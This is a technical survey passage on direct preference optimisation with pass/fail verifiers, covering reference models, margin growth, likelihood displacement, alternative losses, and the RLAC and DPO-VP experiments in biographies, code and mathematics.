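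The preferred side can also contribute only a limited amount to the margin. If a quarter of the reference model's outputs pass, their combined probability can at most quadruple, so their average log-ratio cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39. Individual outputs in a small training set can rise further if the generator memorises them. To reach a margin of 11, where the weight has halved at β = 0.1, the failing outputs would have to become about 15,000 times less likely. Most of a large margin therefore has to come from making failing outputs less likely, and the loss does not specify where their probability should go.

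If the reference model already imitates the preferred outputs perfectly, the limit is zero, and any training must make those outputs less likely on average. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) cites a hypothesis of this kind to explain why preferred outputs often lose probability under DPO. This need not happen when pass/fail verdicts determine which outputs are preferred, because the reference model produces both passes and fails, so the probability of the passes can still rise. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the probability of preferred outputs in their mathematics runs. They also tested an extra loss term, recommended in earlier work, that raises this probability directly, but it brought no benefit.

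### Frozen, moving and absent reference models

Rafailov and colleagues use a frozen copy of the generator's starting point as the reference model. If the model that produced the pairs is no longer available, they first train a reference model to imitate the preferred outputs, so that it at least resembles the missing model.

A frozen reference model penalises every departure from the starting point, including improvements. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this can limit performance. Judging by the earlier figures for verdicts, at β = 0.1 the limit hardly matters for a prompt with a pass rate of 10 per cent but is severe for one with a pass rate of one in a million.

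RLAC instead refreshes the reference model every round, which returns all log-ratios to zero and restarts the penalty from nothing. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) does the same in a different setting, where a model that describes images trains on pairs in stages of rising difficulty. Its stated reason is that hard pairs in the later stages can cause large penalties or vanishing gradients if the reference model is far away. It also derives where *N* such stages lead in theory:

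$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t(x,y)\right)$$

When the reference model is refreshed each round, the rewards from successive rounds add up. If the reward stays the same, *N* rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/*N*, so five rounds at 0.1 restrain the generator only as much as one round at 0.02. Readers therefore can't tell how strongly the generator was restrained from β alone; they also need the number of refreshes. In RLAC, the reward changes between rounds because the critic learns, and the outputs that gain the most probability are those that held up against the critic in every round.

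Refreshing can also happen in the middle of a run. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* introduces TR-DPO ("trust region" DPO), which has two ways of doing this. A hard update copies the generator into the reference model every set number of steps, and a soft update moves the reference model's parameters part of the way towards the generator's. The motive is that, as margins grow, the gradient and curvature of the loss both shrink towards zero, and training on those pairs stalls. A hard update sets the margins back to zero. In the worked example, the weight would return from 0.043 to 0.05, its value before the generator had learned anything from the pair.

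In the extreme case, where the software copied the generator into the reference model after every update, every margin would be zero and every weight would be β/2, so the weighting would have no effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model degenerated when they trained it on fixed data without the weighting. Fresh samples would reduce this problem, because a failing output that has become very unlikely rarely appears in a new pair.

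In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, regular updates to the reference model also reduced the risk of a collapse into very short outputs on mathematics problems. This does not fit well with the idea of the reference model as an anchor, since a frozen one should have held the generator closer to its original behaviour. The anchor may act only through the sampled pairs, as in the three-output example, but their experiments do not test this.

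*Pre-DPO* (2025) trains the generator twice. The first run uses an ordinary preference loss, and the resulting model becomes the reference model for a second run, which starts again from the original generator. The paper's hypothesis is that a good reference model should differ from the generator and indicate where it could improve. This might work through the weight each pair receives in the gradient. If the first run raised a pair's margin by 10, the second run starts that pair at a margin of −10, with a weight of 0.073. If the first run lowered the margin by 10, perhaps because the label conflicts with the rest of the data, the second run starts the pair at +10, with a weight of 0.027. The second run therefore concentrates on the pairs that the first run could learn.

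Other losses drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) compares the two outputs' average log-probabilities per token and trains the generator towards a fixed gap between them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that standard DPO needs about twice the memory and computation because of its second model. However, it also reports that without the KL anchor, a generator is prone to severe degeneration as it assigns extreme probabilities to some outputs.

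*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that training without a reference model is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the generator for keeping its outputs varied. This is in effect the same as using a reference model that gives every string of tokens equal probability. With pass/fail verdicts, the optimal generator would then write gibberish, because nearly all strings are gibberish and raising the relative probability of the passing ones by a factor of 22,000 would not come close to making up for their rarity. Losses without a reference model can work only because training starts from a competent model and stops long before the optimum. They do work in practice, and *Pre-DPO* lists one of them, SimPO, among the methods that can supply its first run.

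### What repeated rounds lead to

With a moving reference model and fresh samples, each round's generator influences the next round's training. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible outputs and a table of the probabilities that each output beats each other one. In every round, the loss reaches its exact minimum. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the loop:

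- λ is the share of sampling that comes from the current generator, with the rest from a fixed source.
- α measures how closely the reference model follows the generator. It is 0 for a frozen reference model and 1 for one that is fully refreshed each round.

Their β is the inverse of the usual one, and the formulas below convert it.

In a single round of training, DPO's optimum is independent of which outputs the pairs come from if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and every output has some chance of being sampled. Under those conditions, one set of rewards minimises the loss on all pairs at once, so their frequency doesn't matter. Otherwise the optimum is a compromise between pairs that depends on how often each is sampled, and collecting more data in the same way does not remove this dependence.

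This bears on a dispute about DPO's target. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that the loss does not lead to π\*, the distribution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived it. Chen and colleagues' analysis does arrive at π\*, but only for Bradley–Terry preferences and full coverage of the outputs. Verdicts with fixed, independent chances of passing meet the first condition, but no real set of samples has full coverage.

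Over many rounds with the same Bradley–Terry rewards, the update rule of Chen and colleagues has a simple consequence. Each round adds *r*/β to an output's log-ratio against the original model, apart from a constant shared by all outputs, and keeps a fraction α of what was there before. The sum *r*/β × (1 + α + α² + …) converges to

$$\frac{r}{\beta\,(1-\alpha)}$$

Training with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 thus leads to the same generator as training with a frozen reference model and β = 0.01. At α = 1 the sum has no limit, and Chen and colleagues prove that if the preferences rank the outputs strictly, the generator eventually puts all its probability on the top one. For α below 1 the generator keeps some variety, but less as β(1 − α) shrinks. Starting from a more varied reference model doesn't prevent this loss of variety.

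Repeatable verdicts leave all correct solutions tied, so they do not rank outputs strictly. In the exact theory, tied outputs keep their relative probabilities, and the generator should converge on the whole set of correct solutions rather than on one. Yet the variety of token choices fell in all of Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO. The theory of strict rankings does not explain that drop, and finite samples and shared parameters are more likely causes. RLAC is closer to that theory, because its outputs differ in how often the critic faults them. If the critic stopped changing, repeated refreshes would drive the generator towards the biography that the critic faulted least often.

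Kang (2026) proves a more reassuring result for a frozen reference model with fresh samples in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Each round, Kang takes the output that the learned reward ranks highest and measures how far its true reward falls below that of the best output. The expected total of these shortfalls stays below a fixed bound, even over unlimited rounds. The proof assumes exact optimisation, Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards, and a single best output that beats all others by a minimum gap. Ties between correct solutions break the last assumption, although choosing any of the tied solutions would lose no true reward. The result also covers only the top-ranked output, so the generator itself may still sample worse ones.

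The loop can also fail to settle at all. Suppose there are three outputs and the preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each output beating the next with probability ½ + *a*. If the fixed source and the original reference model treat all three equally, Chen and colleagues show that DPO keeps oscillating when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\,\beta^2} \;\ge\; 1$$

With a frozen reference model, entirely fresh samples and β = 0.1, a circle in which each output beats the next about 54.3 per cent of the time is enough. If half of the samples come from the fixed source, the threshold rises to 58.7 per cent. If the reference model is fully refreshed every round, any circle is enough as long as some samples are fresh. These thresholds assume that each round trains to the exact minimum, whereas a real round of limited length would take smaller steps.

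Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence, but it is too strict to be very useful. With four outputs, a fixed source that samples them evenly, half of the samples drawn from the generator, and a frozen reference model, β must be above 128. With thousands of possible outputs, it must be far higher. Training with a lower β will not necessarily oscillate.

Pass/fail verdicts cannot produce a circle while the critic stays the same, because each output then has one fixed probability of passing, and the outputs can be ranked by it. If the critic trains alongside the generator, something similar might develop over time. The generator could learn to avoid one type of error, then drift back to it once the critic moves on to another. This mechanism would differ from the fixed circle in the proof, so the proof does not cover it.

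To see how often circles arise, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from human ratings of four model outputs for each of 7,497 prompts. They compared each pair of outputs on one randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity, which makes circles more likely. Even so, only 118 tables contained one. In simulations of DPO on those tables, oscillation grew sharply with a smaller β or a larger share of fresh samples, while α made little difference. On 4,924 tables with a consistent ranking, a smaller β was the main cause of concentration on a single output, and fresh samples slightly reduced it. The simulations update four probabilities directly, so they leave out the way that updating a real language model on one output also changes its other outputs through shared parameters.

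## When a verdict is treated as a certain preference

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts of 1 and 0 as rewards that differ by one. DPO uses only the ranking of the two responses. A repeatable validator such as Math-Verify always ranks a given pair the same way, so the DPO loss treats the preference as certain. The same verdicts can therefore produce very different generators under the two methods, even with the same reference model and β.

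### A finite optimum and a loss with no minimum

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output with reward 1 beats an output with reward 0 with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. In the KL-regularised optimum π\* from the previous section, β times the margin equals the difference in reward. The margin between any pass and any fail is therefore

$$m \;=\; \frac{1-0}{\beta} \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 the margin is 10, the natural logarithm of the earlier factor of about 22,000. The 0.73 depends on using rewards of 1 and 0. Rewards of 2 and 0 would give 0.88 and a margin of 20, but any finite rewards give a finite margin.

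For DPO, let *q* be the share of comparisons that the first output wins. The expected loss and the margin that minimises it are

$$L(m) = -q\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If *q* is 0.73, the best margin is again 10. But a validator that always passes one output and fails the other makes *q* equal to 1. The second term of the loss then disappears, and the first keeps falling as the margin grows. For β = 0.1:

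| Margin | Odds relative to the reference model | Loss if the pass wins 73% of the time | Loss if the pass always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.35 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 3 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 2.69 | 0.00005 |

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty. When a preference is certain, the optimum gives the losing output zero probability whatever the value of β. In a small simulation with three outputs, one of which beat both others, DPO moved all the probability to the winner at every β tested.

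Uncertain verdicts can cause the same problem if each pair occurs only once. In the earlier RLAC example, biography A should win four out of five comparisons with biography B, which implies a finite margin. If the data contain only one comparison and A wins it, A's observed win rate is 100 per cent.

### What stops the margin in practice

Training usually ends long before the margin reaches 100. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that the weight on a pair never reaches zero, but it shrinks roughly in proportion to *e*<sup>−β*m*</sup> once the margin *m* is large. If nothing else changes, the margin grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. At β = 0.1, each further 23 points of margin take about ten times as many updates. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) concludes that β can slow the approach to a degenerate solution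 but cannot change where training ends up.

Fresh sampling also limits further training on a prompt, because each pair needs a failed output. At the pass rate of 99.96 per cent from the earlier example, a set of eight new samples contains a fail only about once in 300 attempts, so the prompt almost stops producing pairs. Offline training, by contrast, reuses the same pair in every pass through the data, however unlikely its dispreferred output has become.

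### When both outputs lose probability

As the three-output example showed, the margin can grow while both outputs become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a drop in the preferred outputs' average log-probability while the loss also falls. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good outputs, but they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

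In an extreme case, DPO's loss can approach its minimum while the generator gives nearly all the probability to outputs that no one has checked. Fisch and colleagues prove that, if every output appears in only one pair and the generator can set each probability freely, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the dispreferred outputs' probabilities approach zero and the preferred outputs keep some probability.

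Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a reason to expect some displacement. They show that the DPO loss is the same whether the KL penalty covers all possible outputs or only those in the training pairs. In the second case, every output in the pairs ends up with at most 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, of its reference probability, as long as some output outside the pairs has at least as high a reward. Pass/fail verdicts easily meet this condition, because any unsampled correct solution has a reward of 1, the same as a correct solution in the pairs.

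Displacement can occur even with short outputs and little data. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

They trace this to how the model represents words. It stores the text so far as one list of numbers and each possible next token as another, and a token becomes more likely as the two lists align. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the list for the text towards the difference between the lists for the two words. Their shared negative meaning largely cancels in that difference, so the update does little to favour negative answers, and "Yes" can align with what remains better than "No" does.

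In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of outputs that the models had written before training. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both outputs were refusals, and a reward model had chosen between them. A validator's pairs avoid that particular problem because they always contain one pass and one fail. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal also tended to score lower here on the researchers' measure of displacement risk.

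### Two solutions that differ in one step

A passing solution and a failing one can share most of their text. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model that gives each token a fixed probability, regardless of its position or context. Suppose its vocabulary has ten equally likely tokens, and two five-token solutions differ in one token, which is 7 in the correct solution and 9 in the incorrect one. The shared tokens cancel in the margin, so training only raises the score of 7 and lowers the score of 9.

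When the margin reaches 8, the probability of a 7 is 0.87, but the probability of each shared token has fallen from 0.10 to 0.016. The correct solution has become about 180 times less likely, and the string "7 7 7 7 7" has a probability of one half. Meanwhile, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37.

A real language model takes context into account, so it won't usually collapse into repeated sevens, but the cancellation remains. Text before the first difference has the same probability in both outputs, so it drops out of the margin exactly. After the difference, DPO raises the probability of each shared token in one context and lowers it in another that the model represents almost identically, so most of the intended update cancels. Side effects can then determine whether the correct solution becomes more or less likely.

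Razin and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of risk, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *H<sub>w</sub>* and *H<sub>l</sub>* are the sums of the model's internal representations over the preferred and dispreferred outputs, the score is

$$\text{CHES} \;=\; H_w \cdot H_l \;-\; \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

In models trained on groups of 512 pairs, the probability of the preferred outputs fell further when the group had higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict the size of the drop. Shared wording alone is therefore a poor guide to the drop, which depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two outputs are.

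High-scoring pairs also tended to have a longer dispreferred output. This is relevant to mathematics because correct solutions in Lanchantin and colleagues' early training tended to be shorter than incorrect ones.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses corrections to a single span of text and mainly trains the model to imitate the corrected span. It also describes a DPO version that compares the correction with the original from the point of failure. This would remove the shared text after the edit from the loss, and the shared text before the edit cancels anyway. The paper leaves a comparison of the two losses to future work.

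### Losses with a finite target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared distance from a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} \;=\; \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

For β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, half the margin of the KL-regularised optimum for verdicts. It is half because the derivation counts each pair in both orders, with a target of 1/β in one order and 0 in the other. Minimising (*m* − 1/β)² + *m*² gives the midpoint, *m* = 1/(2β).

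*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses IPO's target for machine translations paired with human corrections, because the correction is always preferred. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a variant of IPO in an adversarial game because the reward implied by DPO has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty.

When the reference model gives the failing output a much higher probability than the passing one, training can reach a fixed target and still leave the failing output more likely. If the reference log-probabilities are −60 for the pass and −50 for the fail, moving the gap 5 towards the pass, as a target of 5 requires, still leaves the fail about 150 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero IPO loss leaves a pair in the wrong order if the reference model's gap in favour of the fail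 exceeds the target.

IPO does not prevent displacement either, and Razin and colleagues observed it with this loss too. In the ten-token example, the correct solution has already lost 64 per cent of its probability when the margin reaches 5.

Another option is to use the verdicts as numbers. Fisch and colleagues train β*m* to match the difference between two outputs' rewards:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta m\big)^2$$

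For a pass and a fail, the loss has its minimum at exactly 1/β. For two passes or two fails, the minimum is at zero, so the loss can also use pairs that DPO discards. With eight samples, three of them passes, it could use all 28 pairs instead of 15. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss leads to π\* if the pairs cover every possible output. Their method usually needs a trained reward model, but a validator supplies the rewards directly.

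Label smoothing keeps DPO's loss but treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} \;=\; -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The best margin is now (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε). For β = 0.1, an ε of 0.1 gives a margin of 22, and an ε of 0.27 gives 10, which is the KL-regularised optimum. Setting ε to 0.27 restores the uncertainty that the Bradley–Terry model attaches to a one-point difference in reward, and does not imply that 27 per cent of verdicts are wrong.

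Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, classifies label-smoothed DPO (cDPO) as equivalent to DPO, and IPO as different. That classification concerns how the losses rank outputs. In the size of the margin, cDPO is closer to IPO, because both losses reach their minimum at a finite margin. Neither loss constrains the probability of the preferred output itself.

### Losses that support the preferred output

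Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add a term that directly raises the log-probability of the preferred output:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here |*y<sub>w</sub>*| is the output's length in tokens, and α sets the strength of the added term. They used α = 1 and β = 0.1. For a 200-token output, the term's push on the log-probability is 1/200, or 0.005, compared with an initial 0.05 from DPO. DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows and drops below 0.005 at a margin of about 29. The added term's push stays constant, but it does not limit the margin.

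Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and added a human-written solution to the passing solutions for each problem. They then formed ten pairs per problem, each joining a solution with the correct final answer to one with a wrong answer. After one round, accuracy rose from 55.6 to 73.1 per cent with the added term, compared with 61.8 per cent under plain DPO. The preferred solutions became less probable under plain DPO and more probable with the term.

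Imitating the preferred solutions without DPO gave 65.2 per cent accuracy. It also raised the probability of the dispreferred solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones, which may explain why combining imitation with DPO did better. Three more rounds of training with the combined loss brought accuracy to 81.6 per cent.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a penalty only when the preferred output falls below its reference probability. If ℓ<sub>*w*</sub> is that output's log-ratio, the loss is

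$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} \;=\; -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda\max(0,\,-\ell_w)\big]\Big)$$

With λ = 5 and β = 0.1, the loss is 0.55 for log-ratios of +2 and −1 but 2.31 for log-ratios of −5 and −8. Plain DPO gives both pairs a loss of 0.55. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used λ values from 5 to 500.

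*Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that under DPO-Positive, dispreferred outputs still strongly influence training and outputs outside the pairs can still gain probability. It argues that DPO-Positive's penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred output's probability is close to zero. But this depends on λ. With λ = 50, even a 10 per cent fall in that probability reduces the margin by five points.

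A more basic problem is that probability removed from a failing output can move to outputs other than the passing one. In the earlier three-output example, A passes, B fails and the data never include C. A generator could keep A's probability at 0.40, cut B's from 0.40 to 0.02 and raise C's from 0.20 to 0.58. The margin would be about 3 and the DPO-Positive penalty would be zero, but the pass rate would not have improved.

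*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) targets this leak by adding a third, generated output to the usual pair and lowering that output's probability. (The method's abbreviation, DPOP, stands for DPO-Positive in other papers.) If a validator is available, checking the third output first would be safer, since it might be correct.

In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared adding a likelihood term with filtering the training pairs. Both prevented the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Such a strict filter would leave very little training data for hard mathematics problems, which already yield few pairs.

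### Stopping early

Early stopping limits the margin without changing the loss, but all pairs share the same stopping point. Fisch and colleagues point out that similar pairs deteriorate sooner, so stopping early enough to protect them may undertrain the model on more distinct pairs.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on fixed pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the trained model's summaries better than the original model's 51.8 per cent of the time after one pass through the data, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. Stopping after one pass would have avoided the decline in quality, but many preferred summaries had already become less probable by then. Of those, 99.6 per cent became even less probable in each of the next three passes.

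Their alternative, SquaredPO, multiplies each log-ratio by the output's reference probability divided by its current probability. This strengthens the restraint on an output as it becomes less likely. SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 51 per cent throughout, so it prevented the decline but hardly improved on the original model.

SquaredPO may also suit verdicts poorly. If the probability of the dispreferred output is held fixed, the loss is lowest when the preferred output is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as under the reference model. The probability of a rare correct solution often needs to increase much more than that.

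### Freshly sampled pairs

In the "No" and "Never" experiment, the probability of "Yes" rose while the data stayed fixed. If the generator had kept sampling, it would soon have produced "Yes", and a validator would have failed it. Fresh samples can therefore reveal that probability is moving to bad outputs that are not in the original pairs.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses updates of this kind. Averaged over all pairs, an update raises an output's probability if that output wins more often than the generator's implied rewards predict. A pass always beats a fail, and the predicted chance of this is always below 1, so passes should gain probability. But real updates use a finite batch, and the paper connects displacement to the difference between that batch and the full average.

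*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) studies DPO when the preferred outputs are fixed and the current generator writes the dispreferred ones. It proves that DPO then behaves almost like supervised training on the preferred outputs, which would raise their probability. The dispreferred outputs in the proof are ordinary samples that need not have failed a check.

The recent measurements of displacement come mainly from fixed data. Pipano and colleagues used fixed summaries, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* reported that the preferred and rejected outputs both lost probability when a 410-million-parameter model was trained on a fixed set of human preferences. Lanchantin and colleagues found no substantial fall in the preferred output's probability and no benefit from the added likelihood term, but they resampled at least every 100 updates in most of their mathematics runs.

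Plain DPO can lower the probability of preferred solutions even when the generator wrote them itself, if the pairs go stale during training. This happened to Pang and colleagues, who drew most of their solutions from the model under training but trained on each batch for up to 5,000 updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, still reflects this result and recommends the added term for reasoning tasks, with the same weight as the DPO loss. The different results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the term matters less when samples are fresh, but the two teams also used different models and datasets.

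## The case for training on preference pairs

Researchers still train on preference pairs despite the failures described above, partly because pairs are easy to work with. Each update works much like ordinary supervised training on stored text. Supporters also argue that training on pairs can match reinforcement learning with less hardware, and that it can let a generator learn from outputs it would rarely write itself.

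### A simpler training run

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard for reinforcement learning on language models, trains a second network alongside the generator. This value network predicts the reward that an unfinished output will earn, and the update depends on the difference between the actual and predicted reward. Developers also have to scale the rewards and decide how heavily to penalise the generator for moving away from the reference model. Wu and colleagues chose DPO for RLAC because it learns from binary preferences "without requiring explicit reward scaling or KL-penalty tuning". They consider PPO and GRPO possible replacements for DPO.

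Part of this argument applies only to PPO, because GRPO also has no value network and uses the group's average instead. DPO still has a KL penalty, which β controls implicitly. But β may need little tuning in practice, and three of the 2026 systems described below use the same value, 0.1.

Some reinforcement learning setups have dropped the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained a family of open language models. They removed the penalty from their version of GRPO and report that training remained stable. Without the penalty, GRPO doesn't need a reference model. DPO still does, but if the preference pairs are fixed, the software can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them.

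The practical case for preference pairs is stronger when it rests on generation time. The Olmo 3 reasoning models generated outputs averaging more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and generating them took far longer than training on them. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated outputs and eight performed updates, and the eight spent 75 per cent of their time waiting. In one representative run, the update took 125 of the 1,000 seconds in a training step. The engineers more than tripled the speed of generation, mostly by letting machines load new parameters in the middle of an output.

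A team that trains on stored pairs doesn't need this machinery. It can generate a large batch of outputs first, then use the same machines for training. The outputs grow stale during training, but the Olmo 3 system also tolerates some staleness because its generating machines do not wait for each update to finish. The two approaches therefore differ less in this respect than you might expect from their descriptions.

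### What RLAC achieved with pairs

Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, to write biographies of 120 people and tested the models on 50 others. They measured FactScore, the share of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supports. They mainly compared their method with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact in every output before forming preference pairs.

| Model and length | FactScore before training | FactTune-FS | RLAC | Checks by FactTune-FS | Checks by RLAC |
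|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, four sentences | 0.610 | 0.754 | 0.776 | 214,911 | 57,600 |
| 4 billion, eight sentences | 0.619 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 341,657 | 48,000 |
| 8 billion, four sentences | 0.696 | 0.786 | 0.796 | 168,735 | 38,400 |
| 8 billion, eight sentences | 0.653 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 438,949 | 76,800 |

One round covers 120 people, with ten biographies each and four proposed claims per biography. That makes 4,800 checks per round, so 76,800 checks correspond to 16 rounds. The larger model's score on eight-sentence biographies first fell to 0.641, while the critic was still proposing minor or mistaken faults, and then rose to 0.889.

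RLAC's saving in checks is better supported than its lead in accuracy. It led in all four settings, but by only 0.010 to 0.042, and the test covered 50 people. In the last setting, its biographies had fewer false facts than those of FactTune-FS (3.0 against 3.8) but also slightly fewer true ones (24.3 against 25.1).

These results provide little evidence of DPO's merits as a loss, because every method in the biography experiment used it. A third method formed its pairs from the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, and reached only 0.723 in the last setting. The experiment therefore compares ways of obtaining preferences. It shows that DPO can work well with a critic's narrow checks, but GRPO might have done as well with the same verdicts.

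The programming experiment compares DPO with reinforcement learning, though the methods differ in other ways too. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the base model and an instruction-tuned one. They compared RLAC with two methods from an earlier project, AceCoder. Both use reinforcement learning, AceCoder-Rule with a binary reward from a fixed set of tests and AceCoder-RM with scores from a reward model.

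| Starting model | Before training | AceCoder-RM | AceCoder-Rule | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Instruction-trained | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

The scores are averages over nine benchmark results. RLAC achieved its small lead with 2,000 training problems, about 9 per cent of the 22,000 its rivals used, and ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for AceCoder-Rule. But RLAC differs from AceCoder-Rule in its loss, its source of tests and its number of problems, and the critic's targeted tests could account for the whole lead. Wu and colleagues did not compare RLAC trained with DPO to RLAC trained with GRPO.

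### Competing with reinforcement learning on four GPUs

Results in mathematics, where a verdict doesn't require a critic, challenge reinforcement learning more directly. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 of the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. They call the result DPO-VP, for "verifiable pairs", because the final answers determine the pairs.

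Training lasted six rounds, each with new samples. Performance had nearly levelled off after three, so Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 for the fourth and fifth rounds and to 1.2 for the last. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more varied, and more varied samples can also yield more pairs.

The comparison covers several models that other teams had trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues averaged accuracy over five tests, and DPO-VP looks competitive on that average. But AMC 2023 has only 40 problems and AIME 2024 only 30, so a single AIME problem moves the average by two-thirds of a point. The last column below leaves out both tests.

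| Model | Average of five tests | Average of the three larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| DPO-VP | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| GRPO-Zero | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| PURE-VR | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 48.7 | 53.0 |

DPO-VP solved 27 of the 40 AMC problems, while the reinforcement learning models solved 22 to 24. Much of its overall standing comes from those few extra problems. On the larger tests, it ties with GRPO-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero and falls about four points behind the other two models. The paper also reports SimpleRL-Zero's average inconsistently, giving it as 48.8 in the introduction. DPO-VP appears to achieve most, but not all, of the improvement that reinforcement learning does.

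DPO-VP did so with little compute. On four A800 GPUs, each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training, and the whole run finished in about a day. It can also run on a single GPU over two or three days. SimpleRL-Zero, which used reinforcement learning, needed 32 of the faster H100 GPUs for a day and a half, or 48 GPU-days against about four for DPO-VP. But PURE-VR also used reinforcement learning and needed only eight A100 GPUs for one day. Its eight GPU-days are a sixth of SimpleRL-Zero's total and about twice DPO-VP's. Much of the difference in compute between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero may therefore come from how each team set up its run rather than from the loss.

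Working with pairs let Tu and colleagues alternate between sampling and training on the same few GPUs, but sampling still took at least twice as long as training.

In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues ran a single round of DPO on more general models. Training on pairs based on final answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 56.7 to 63.0 per cent, slightly above the 62.5 per cent it reached by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose only from 25.4 to 25.7 per cent. A shortage of pairs is unlikely to be the whole reason. On MATH-500, one of the four tests, Llama produced at least one right answer in eight attempts for nearly half of the problems, so many training problems should have yielded pairs.

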